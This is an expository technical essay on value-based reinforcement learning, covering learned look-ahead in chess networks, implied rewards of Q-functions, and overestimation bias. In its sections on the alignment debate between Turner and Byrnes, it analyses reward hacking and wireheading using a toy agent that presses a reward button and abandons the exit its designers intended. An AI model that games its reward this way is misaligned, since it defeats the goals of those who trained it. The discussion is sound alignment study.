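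A network can store more foresight through better design as well as greater size. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that a transformer with a better encoding of how squares relate matches earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. Leela's developers released a network of this type, trained to reproduce how often a tree search had visited each move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from that network. They are concerned that a network trained to imitate a search may not be the best one to use without search, because the visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move and the training positions come from stronger games played with search.

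They therefore let the network play itself for 2,000 training steps, with a single evaluation per position and no tree search. It chooses moves with its policy output, so the critic only matters during training. There the critic estimates how much better or worse each move turned out than expected:

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected score of the player to move, and the first term flips it because the opponent moves next. Training makes moves with a positive $A$ more probable, while a penalty stops the network from dropping moves that the original network rated as promising.

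The gains were modest. The method's main configuration raised puzzle accuracy from 93.85% to 94.87%. The best-rated variant gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues caution that this variant was the best of many configurations, so luck probably accounts for part of the margin.

The original network's accuracy fell with depth, from 99.94% on mates in one to 98.8% on mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Self-play raised the figure for mates in four to about 81%. It mostly promoted moves that the original had nearly chosen, since the correct move had ranked second in 71% of the positions the original got wrong. None of the 390 positions where the original gave the solution less than a 5% chance improved, because self-play can only reinforce moves that it samples.

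A network can look further ahead in sharp positions and still play worse overall. In a control experiment, supervised training on puzzle solutions raised puzzle accuracy to 96.80%, far more than self-play did, but cut the network's playing rating by 258 points. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop to the training positions, which came from puzzles rather than the network's own games.

### Look-ahead inside the network

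So far the search has taken place during training or in the engine that produced the labels, but a network can also look ahead while it computes its outputs. TreeQN is designed to do this. It turns the current state into an abstract representation, predicts a next representation and a reward for each action, and repeats these predictions from each new representation to a fixed depth. Then it estimates values at the ends of the branches and passes them back to the root, where they become the $Q$ values. A version that searched four moves deep in the corridor would have 16 branches, like the planner, and the agent would still choose its action by comparing two $Q$ values. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary DQN with a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

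Evidence that networks can learn to look ahead comes mostly from Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network, a transformer that keeps a separate representation for each square of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that the best move changed, ran both versions through the network, and copied the representation of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move much less likely, the replaced representation must have held information the network needed.

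The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the immediate one, was unusually important. Altering the network's activations on that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square unrelated to the line reduced them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often passed information from the square of the next move back to the square of the immediate move. A simple classifier could predict the player's next move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela does this in every position, and their selection of positions favours sacrifices, where the effects were strongest.

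Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the same representations further and found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh half-move (counting each side's moves separately), although they were faint by then. When he disrupted the squares belonging to one winning line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it had represented both. However, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters a great deal when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other positions.

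Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined the larger network that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned. They broke its computation into features, such as "the enemy rook defends this square", and measured which features influenced each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network appears to assess its candidates largely in parallel.

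In one position from a study by Miłosz and colleagues, White can checkmate with a single queen move. The network gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the mate raised the mating move to 91.7%. A program that checked every legal move would find the mate, so the network isn't doing an exhaustive search there, even of depth one. Such misses are rare, at about a dozen in 20,000 mates in one by the study's figures.

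*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) raises the most serious objection to inferring behaviour from these mechanisms. They fed the activations of each intermediate layer directly into Leela's policy output to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, an intermediate layer had the right answer and the final output did not. The look-ahead was still intact in these puzzles. The same squares and the same attention head had similar effects, although the classifier was less accurate for the player's next move, at up to 79% against 90% for solved puzzles.

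In the late layers, the network's preference moved away from threats and sacrifices towards safe moves. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar push at its best setting raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The losses suggest that the late-layer preference is sometimes useful. Playing from the last layer rather than the one before it also raises the network's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268, so the layer that discards these solutions improves play in most other positions.

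Sandmann and colleagues don't dispute that Leela looks ahead, but their result shows that the outcome of the look-ahead is one of several influences on the move, and that a safe-looking alternative can outweigh a forced win. In an engine that searches explicitly, by contrast, the search results determine the move. With the self-play search used in Leela's training, an average of 93.1% of the same network's visits went to the correct move in these puzzles.

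Leela's critic is its value output, which uses the same shared layers as the policy output. In 97.0% of their puzzles, the critic rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move. A one-ply search with that critic would therefore usually have ranked the solution above the policy's move. This fits the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, where Leela's value network had a 126-point advantage over its policy network. Part of that advantage may come from judging positions one move later, when less foresight is needed.

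It is unclear how likely a DQN is to learn such look-ahead. Leela was trained to reproduce the output of a tree search, but a DQN is not. The closest evidence comes from Bush and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that an agent trained without a model had learned to plan internally in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. That agent was not a DQN either, so the 2019 suggestion is plausible but untested in DQNs.

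## What the value function encodes as a target

A greedy agent's foresight is in its critic, so the critic is the obvious place to look for the agent's objective. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q$, but $Q$ is not simply its objective, because each $Q$ value combines several quantities and the greedy rule uses only part of the result.

### What goes into one number

In the corridor, moving right in B has the value 0.81. This number depends on the reward, on how the environment responds to moves, on the discount factor, and on how the agent will act afterwards. Changing any one of them changes the number:

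| Change to the corridor | Value of right in B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Entering E pays 2 instead of 1 | 1.62 |
| Every step except the last costs 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Each move fails one time in five and leaves the agent in place | 0.752 |
| $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.25 |
| After this move, the agent tosses a coin at every step | 0.425 |

A value alone is not enough to identify the factors that produced it. For example, the 0.425 in the last row is also what a perfect player would expect with a discount factor of about 0.652.

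The assumption about later actions depends on the learning method. Q-learning assumes greedy play, while Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent really takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Sarsa's estimates approach the values of the policy in use, including its random moves. If one action in ten is random, the corridor agent accidentally moves left one time in twenty, and the value of right in B is 0.793 instead of 0.81. The difference is small because an accident in the corridor delays the agent by only two steps. In the cliff example, an accident loses the agent 100 points, which is enough to change its route. If someone froze the Sarsa table and switched off the random moves, the agent would still take the long way round, because the learned values include the risk of falling.

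### What the greedy rule uses

Because the greedy rule uses only the order of the numbers within a row, for any function $c(s)$ and any positive function $k(s)$,

$$\arg\max_a \left[\, k(s)\,Q(s,a) + c(s) \,\right] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Adding 0.5 to both entries for C raises right to 1.4 and left to 1.229. No policy in the corridor can earn a return of 1.4, but the agent's behaviour doesn't change, because as long as every action stays available, it depends only on which entry in each row is largest.

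This freedom applies to a frozen agent that compares $Q$ values. An agent that runs a one-ply search with state values compares different states, so an error of 0.5 in C's value can mislead it. From D, it would score left at $0.9 \times 1.4 = 1.26$ and right at 1, so it would turn back from the exit. The $Q$ agent has the same problem if it resumes learning, because its target for left in D is also 1.26. With a learning rate of 1, a single update there would turn it around, though further training would eventually remove the error.

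Adding $c(s)$ has a well-known counterpart on the reward side. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, and these can distort the behaviour they were meant to encourage. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus is safe. It uses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state, plus a final term that vanishes if $\Phi$ is zero where episodes end or if the path goes on forever and $\Phi$ is bounded. Every policy's return from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and every optimal action value in state $s$ shifts by $-\Phi(s)$.

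Adding $c(s)$ to the rows of an optimal table therefore gives the same table as training on a shaped reward with $\Phi = -c$. With 0.5 added to C's row, shaping adds 0.5 to the reward for any step out of C and subtracts 0.45 for any step into it. The 0.5 comes one step after the 0.45, so discounting reduces it to 0.45 and the two cancel.

### The reward a table implies

The Bellman optimality equation computes $Q$ from a reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives, for any table or network,

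$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The implied reward is $R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$, and $Q$ is exactly the table of optimal action values for it. Substituting $R_Q$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation gives $Q(s,a)$, so $Q$ solves the equation. It is also the only solution. Suppose $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ both solve the equation, and let $d$ be the largest difference between their entries. Their maxima in any next state differ by at most $d$, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$. Since the right-hand sides equal $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, $d \le \gamma d$, which means $d = 0$ when $\gamma < 1$. The true optimal values always solve the equation, so they must be $Q$, and acting greedily on $Q$ is optimal for $R_Q$.

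Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each entry in the optimal corridor table recovers the reward. Right in D yields $1 - 0 = 1$, and right in C yields $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. Left in A yields $0.6561 - 0.9 \times 0.729 = 0$, and the other five entries also yield 0.

An imperfect table implies something else. Take the action values of the coin-tossing agent, which are correct for that agent but too low for a good player. Because $Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$, the formula becomes

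$$R_Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s') - \max_{a'} Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

The implied reward still gives 1 for entering E, but it also gives penalties of 0.259 for entering D, 0.152 for entering C, 0.080 for entering B and 0.025 for ending a move in A. These penalties are not part of the environment. Each one equals the discounted gain that the coin-tossing policy would get in the next cell by picking the better action there once. The greedy agent walks straight to E, which is optimal with or without the penalties.

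The implied reward equals the training reward minus the expected temporal-difference error, computed with a greedy target as in Q-learning. The two rewards are equal where training has reduced this error to zero. Training did not reduce the error in states the agent never visited, so the implied reward there can be anything.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses this inverse to show that a small change in the reward can change which actions are best. The proof starts from a reward under which two actions tie for best in some state. It raises the $Q$ value of one of them by a small $\varepsilon$ and computes the reward that the new $Q$ implies. The new reward differs from the old by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ anywhere, yet the raised action is now the only best one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the reward changes by at most 0.0019. By contrast, changing the reward by at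 most $\delta$ changes the optimal $Q$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the jump in the best action comes entirely from the argmax.

Xu applies the result to language models. If training rewards only a correct final answer, many ways of reaching it earn the same reward, and a small penalty for length or a small bonus for formatting then determines which scores highest. Xu supports this mostly by reinterpreting other groups' findings, along with some controlled experiments. The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, which trained networks only approximate.

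Scaling a row shows how wide the choice of rewards is. Doubling the entries for C gives 1.8 for right and 1.458 for left, and the implied reward now charges 0.81 for entering C, then pays 0.9 for leaving it to the right and 0.729 for leaving it to the left. Shaping alone would pay 0.9 in both directions. The missing 0.171 is an extra penalty on an action the agent never takes. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule, extending earlier work. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when

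$$R(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi(a|s)=0] + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

for some $V$ and some non-negative $\zeta$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for actions that $\pi$ never takes and 0 for the rest. So the designer of such a reward can penalize untaken actions by any amount and then apply any shaping. In the corridor, the policy of always moving right leaves four free penalties and four free values of $V$, as many free numbers as the reward has entries. The only restriction is that the penalties can't be negative.

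### A wall between C and D

The last term in that formula contains $s'$, so it depends on which states the actions lead to. The implied reward does too, which has a strange consequence for a frozen critic.

Suppose someone builds a wall between C and D after training, and the agent keeps its old table. From A, it walks to C, where the table lists 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. It pushes right against the wall, stays in C, and repeats the same choice forever because the values don't change.

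This is optimal behaviour for the implied reward under the new dynamics. Right in C now leads back to C, so

$$R_Q(C,\text{right}) = 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.09$$

and pushing forever earns $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, the number in the table. Left in C still pays nothing. Someone who knew only the table and the walled corridor would conclude that the agent likes pushing walls. Someone who knew the table and the original corridor would conclude that it wants to reach E. The numbers in the agent are identical in the two cases, so a frozen $Q$ determines no reward until the dynamics are given.

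A description of the target must also specify the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$, the implied reward is $Q$ itself, so an agent that greedily maximizes $Q$ is both a short-sighted maximizer of a reward called $Q$ and a far-sighted maximizer of $R_Q$. Both descriptions predict the same action in every state, and nothing in the table or the argmax favours either. The table's history favours the second, because Q-learning used $\gamma = 0.9$ to produce the table.

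If learning continues, the agent soon stops pushing. With a learning rate of 0.5, each push multiplies the value of right in C by 0.95, since the target is 0.9 times the current value. After five pushes it is about 0.696, below the 0.729 for left, and the agent turns around. With enough wandering, all the values in A, B and C would shrink towards zero, which is correct, since the agent can no longer reach any reward from those states.

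### Every table is optimal for something

The proof above requires only that the entries of $Q$ be finite, so even if the corridor table is filled with random numbers, the greedy agent is optimal for some reward. Calling an agent optimal for its implied reward therefore gives no information about the agent, since this is true of every agent. An all-zero reward shows this more simply, because every policy is optimal for it.

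The same argument extends to systems not trained as critics. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, so if only two tokens are available, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. They prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards and optimal $Q$-functions in this process correspond one to one.

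Their $Q$ is a "soft" one, which belongs to an agent that is rewarded for keeping its choices varied and for staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A smooth version of the maximum replaces the hard one, and $\beta$ sets how smooth it is:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s) - V(s')$$

The second equation is the implied reward again, without a discount factor. Rafailov and colleagues treat the logits as $Q$ and conclude that any language model, even one with random weights, is optimal for some reward over tokens. They acknowledge that this reward may be badly behaved. Adding the same constant to all the logits in a state doesn't change the probabilities, but it shifts the implied reward by a potential-based term, as in the corridor.

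When a model writes all of a text, a fixed set of logits determines a reward because the dynamics are fixed, meaning that adding a token to the text always has the same result. Once a user or a tool writes part of the text, what follows a token depends on something outside the model, and the logits no longer determine a reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without building a separate reward model. After DPO, the implied reward of each token is $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities in the trained model and in the reference model. In one hand-picked example, Rafailov and colleagues edited a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250,000 dollars and the position to a management job. The implied reward singled out the erroneous tokens. They also tested beam search, which keeps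 several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. They argue that this amounts to searching for high implied reward. With five beams, the model's summaries won 10 to 15% more comparisons, judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and won less often.

A trained model's implied reward can be meaningful, even though every model trivially has one. Optimizing harder for it changed the output systematically, first improving it and then shifting it in a direction nobody had asked for.

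Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning routinely face triviality because they try to recover a reward from behaviour. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an expert chooses actions by a softmax over its optimal $Q$ values. The difference between two actions' $Q$ values then equals the difference between the logs of their probabilities. The paper uses this to set up a system of linear equations for the rewards in each state, and proves that the system always has a solution. The coefficients in each row sum to zero, so the solution is never unique. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all actions in a state gives another solution.

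The recovered reward was still useful. Kalweit and colleagues recovered a reward from about 30 minutes of simulated driving, then trained an agent on it with added lane-changing rules that the original driver had not followed. The agent drove competently. Imitating the driver's actions wouldn't have shown what to do when the rules forbade them. The inferred reward supported a prediction about a new situation, so it provides more information than a proof that such a reward exists.

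In the corridor, too, a reward is informative if it is simpler than the table. The reward "1 for entering E, 0 otherwise" describes the table's eight numbers in one short sentence and also covers other starting cells and longer corridors. The reward implied by a random table takes eight numbers to describe, as many as the table itself.

### Which one is the objective?

The target could now be the $Q$ function itself, the implied reward, or the reward that the environment gives. In the original corridor with a fully trained table, all three predict a walk to E. Their predictions differ when the setup changes. The table below uses the implied reward computed in the original corridor, before the change.

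| Change | $Q$ predicts | Implied reward predicts | Current reward predicts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping the wall in A now pays 1, E pays nothing; critic frozen | right | right | left | goes right |
| Wall between C and D, new door from A into E; critic frozen | in C, push right | in C, go back to A's door | in C, go back to A's door | pushes right |
| Someone overwrites left in B with 0.9; critic frozen | in B, go left | right | right | shuttles between A and B |
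| Same as the first change, but learning resumes with exploration | right | right | left | goes right at first, left in the end |

$Q$ predicts every move of a frozen agent because the agent consists of little more than $Q$ and an argmax. But $Q$ is an odd objective, since it ranks moves one state at a time and doesn't specify where the agent should end up. It also can't serve as a reward in the ordinary sense. An agent that received $Q(s,a)$ as its reward at every step, and maximized the discounted total, would never leave the corridor. Moving back and forth between C and D would give it a discounted total of about 8.5, while entering E would give it 1 and end the episode.

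*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies the same confusion in systems that learn a reward from people's judgements. A person may rate a state highly because good things are likely to follow from it, even though nothing good happens in the state itself. Common methods then assign the state a high reward, so the learned reward confuses what the person wants with what leads to it. Reading $Q$ as the greedy agent's goal repeats the mistake, since D has value 1 only because it is next to E.

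The implied reward predicts well only while both the dynamics and the critic stay the same. It misses the pushing in the second row, the shuttling in the third and the eventual turn to the left in the fourth. Recomputing it after the change restores the fit, but only by copying the new behaviour from $Q$. The current reward fails all three tests on the frozen agent but gets the last row right. It predicts where learning will lead, so it describes the learning algorithm more than the agent at any one moment. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between target states and success metrics. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, revises its goals as well as optimizing its actions, which is all an agent does once its training has ended.

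### Reward as a teacher

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. On his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can by pressing a button. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. Learning later that the button exists gives the robot no particular reason to grab it, since thoughts about buttons never preceded a reward. Turner expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't primarily value their reward signal, and he objects to treating a reward function as a description of what the agent or its designer wants.

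He defines a "reward optimizer" in testable terms, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Like the interventions above, this tests what the agent chooses when reward and task completion diverge.

Turner wrote mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which rewards adjust the policy directly. Value-based methods look like a harder case for him, because value iteration provably spreads a large reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. He accepts the theorem but disputes its relevance, because it requires the agent to try everything, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

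A third action in cell A illustrates both sides of this argument. Suppose the agent can press a button there that gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent in place. If the agent never presses it during training, the entry for pressing stays at zero, and the greedy agent walks past the button to E. If the agent presses it once by accident while still learning with a learning rate of 0.5, the entry jumps to $0.5 \times (2 + 0.9 \times 0.729) \approx 1.33$, well above the 0.729 for moving right. From then on, the agent presses the button whenever it is in A. With further training, the value of pressing approaches 20, which raises the value of moving toward A from the other cells until the agent turns away from the exit even in D.

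The disagreement is therefore partly about exploration. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's argument, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is correct about where the values end up if they are stored in a table and exploration continues. But the theorem guarantees nothing for a frozen network that has seen only a tiny part of its environment, and Turner's description is better there. Turner has since become less confident about language models, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning could then reinforce thoughts about reward that the robot in his example never had.

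Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, treats the learned value function as the seat of the agent's motivation. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires, and a simple-minded demon, who edits them. When DEDRA has wanted something more or less than its reward justified, the demon adjusts the desire to reduce the discrepancy. The desires represent the learned value function and a learned reward model, and the demon represents the learning rule. DEDRA and the demon together form a reward maximizer, but DEDRA alone is generally trying to do something other than maximize reward.

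The demon acts only on prediction errors, which explains how Byrnes and Turner reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Once a child has learned that eating candy predicts a pleasant reward, the errors disappear, so later learning that certain brain signals predict the same reward doesn't make the child want the signals. Likewise, a finished table in the corridor doesn't change, even if another feature of the environment predicts the reward equally well.

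Byrnes limits his account to model-based agents, where the programmers build in a world model and a planner. He says that a model-free agent may or may not plan, depending on its network, and that its goal may or may not match the reward. DEDRA's desires attach to things in her model of the world, such as candy or friends, whereas the corridor table has no entry for being in E, only scores for moves in the four other cells. The greedy agent's critic drives its behaviour, as desires do in Byrnes's account, but it is hard to say what the agent's desires would be about.

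Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning about the world from updating desires. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates a belief but still wants the same things. Likewise, a planner with a world model could learn about the corridor's wall and new door while its state values stay frozen. Looking one move ahead from C, it would still push against the wall, because staying put scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and moving to B scores 0.729. Looking three moves ahead, it would find the door, which scores 0.81, while three pushes score only 0.656. A greedy $Q$ agent can store what it learns about the door only in $Q$, so freezing its critic stops both kinds of learning.

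In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, Byrnes defines outer alignment as the reward function agreeing with what the designers want, and inner alignment as the value function correctly estimating the value of plans by the standard of that reward. The frozen agent at the wall lacks inner alignment. The agent at the button has it, since pressing the button does yield the most reward, but lacks outer alignment if its designers wanted it to reach the exit.

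Byrnes thinks that continued updating tends to push an agent towards exploiting flaws in its reward function, and that stopping the updates leaves its desires poorly fitted to situations they were not shaped for. In the corridor, an agent that keeps learning and exploring will eventually find the button, while a frozen one will keep pushing against the wall. Byrnes offers no general solution, though he considers pausing only some updates, in some situations, more promising than freezing all of them.

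## How taking the maximum favours overestimated actions

Every learned critic contains errors. If some estimates in a state are too high and others too low, the highest one is more likely to be too high. Economists call the same effect at auctions the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overrated the item.

Suppose $n$ actions are equally good, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest exceeds the true value by an average of $0.56\sigma$ with two actions, $1.03\sigma$ with four, and $1.82\sigma$ with 18, as in Atari games. The two-action figure follows because the larger of the errors $x$ and $y$ equals $\frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}$, where the first term has expectation zero and the second has expectation $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}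 \approx 0.56\sigma$.

The errors don't have to be normal or independent for the maximum to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the errors of $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. Random rewards, scarce data and an inflexible network can all cause such errors. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. When one action is far better than the rest, the maximum nearly always falls on it, and its error averages out.

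### How the error spreads

When several actions are equally good, the bias doesn't make the choice worse, since any of them is correct, but it does harm training. The target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ contains the inflated maximum, so the update carries the overestimate back to the previous state.

Suppose every such maximum is too high by the same amount $c$. The target is then $(r + \gamma c) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so the agent learns as if each step that doesn't end the episode gave an extra reward of $\gamma c$. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never left would appear to collect $0.9c/(1-0.9) = 9c$. Once $c$ exceeds 1/9, this is more than the reward of 1 from E, and the greedy agent turns away from the exit even in D. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens once $c$ exceeds about 0.01.

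Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived this threshold in the form $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$. The threshold describes a worst case because the bias stays this large only if the actions nearly tie in every state. Thrun and Schwartz expected more near-ties in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to equally good places, than in board games, where good moves are scarce.

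The prediction was tested on a simulated robot with five movements that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the most successful function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With a less successful one, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in this task can exceed 1.

Two decades later, van Hasselt and his co-authors found overestimation in DQN on all 49 Atari games they tested, even though the games were deterministic and the network was flexible. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose. In Pong, it played optimally despite overestimating slightly. An equal error everywhere would not change the ranking of actions, but in practice the error differs between states, and bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better.

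### Selecting with one estimate, evaluating with another

The maximum does two jobs with the same numbers, selecting an action and supplying its value. An error that gets an action selected therefore also inflates the value that goes into the target. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables and splits the jobs between them. Each transition updates one table, picked at random. When chance picks $Q_1$, that table selects the next action, $b = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$, but $Q_2$ supplies its value for the target:

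$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_2(s', b)$$

The entry $Q_1(s,a)$ then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $y$. When chance picks $Q_2$, the tables swap roles.

The two tables learn from different transitions, so an action whose value in $Q_1$ is too high by chance is no more likely than any other to have too high a value in $Q_2$. This removes the bias when the actions are equally good.

When the actions' true values differ, using two tables underestimates the maximum, whereas using one overestimates it. Suppose two actions have true values 1 and 0, and the errors in both tables have a standard deviation of 1. $Q_1$ selects the worse action 24% of the time, and the $Q_2$ estimate for that action averages 0, so the overall average is 0.76 when the true maximum is 1. A single table would give an average of 1.20. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning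 with Two-Sample Testing*, review evidence that neither kind of error always hurts learning. Which does more harm depends on factors such as the randomness of the environment and the number of actions.

Double DQN adapts the idea to neural networks with almost no extra computation. The current network selects the next action, and the time-delayed copy that DQN already keeps evaluates it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN. When each game started from a position taken from a human expert's play, the medians were 47.5% and 88.4%. Both comparisons used settings tuned for DQN.

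However, a delayed copy shares most of its errors with the original. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where both DQN and Double DQN scored zero in the 2015 tests. Their agent trains two sets of action values on separate batches of data and uses each set to evaluate the actions the other selects. Both sets share the same hidden layers. The agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47, and its aggregate score was 31% higher.

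Separating the two estimators more fully reduced overestimation again but did not improve the scores. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's, a smaller gain than with shared layers. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and made the scores substantially worse on the 11 games used for this test. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that training on separate data requires each network to generalize more. So overestimation is only one of several things that determine how well an agent plays.

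### What an error can cost

How much return can a greedy agent lose if its critic is slightly wrong? Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, so that $|Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le e$ everywhere. Let $a^*$ be the best action in a state and $b$ the action with the highest estimate. Then

$$Q^*(s,a^*) - e \;\le\; Q(s,a^*) \;\le\; Q(s,b) \;\le\; Q^*(s,b) + e$$

so choosing $b$ once costs at most $2e$. The agent makes such a choice in every state it visits. If $L$ is its largest total loss from any state, that loss is at most $2e$ now plus a discounted loss of at most $L$ from the next state onward:

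$$L \le 2e + \gamma L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee (1994) published this result for Q-learning in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, extending an earlier bound by Bertsekas. Their bound on the loss is $20e$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $200e$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The loss in the corridor can reach this limit. In A, the optimal values are 0.729 for right and 0.6561 for left, an action gap of 0.0729. If the entry for right is 0.03645 too low and the entry for left is 0.03645 too high, the two tie at 0.69255. An agent that breaks ties in favour of left then stays in A forever and loses the whole 0.729, which is exactly $20 \times 0.03645$. Smaller errors change no choice in the corridor, so they cause no loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap in A shrinks to about 0.0097, so errors of 0.005 can trap the agent.

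In practice, $e$ is unknown because measuring it requires $Q^*$, but the largest expected temporal-difference error $\delta$ can be estimated from experience. Since $e$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $20{,}000\,\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) applies a similar bound, also with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, to an agent that repeatedly evaluates and then improves its policy. If each evaluation is accurate to within $\delta$ everywhere, the loss after many rounds is at most $6\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail completely while losing little discounted return, because with a low enough discount factor, the difference in return between reaching a distant goal and never reaching it is tiny.

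The bound covers the worst arrangement of errors. For random errors, the average cost depends on how the action gap compares with the noise. Here is the cost of one choice between two actions whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$:

| Action gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 47% | $0.047\sigma$ |
| $1\sigma$ | 24% | $0.240\sigma$ |
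| $3\sigma$ | 1.7% | $0.051\sigma$ |
| $5\sigma$ | 0.02% | $0.001\sigma$ |

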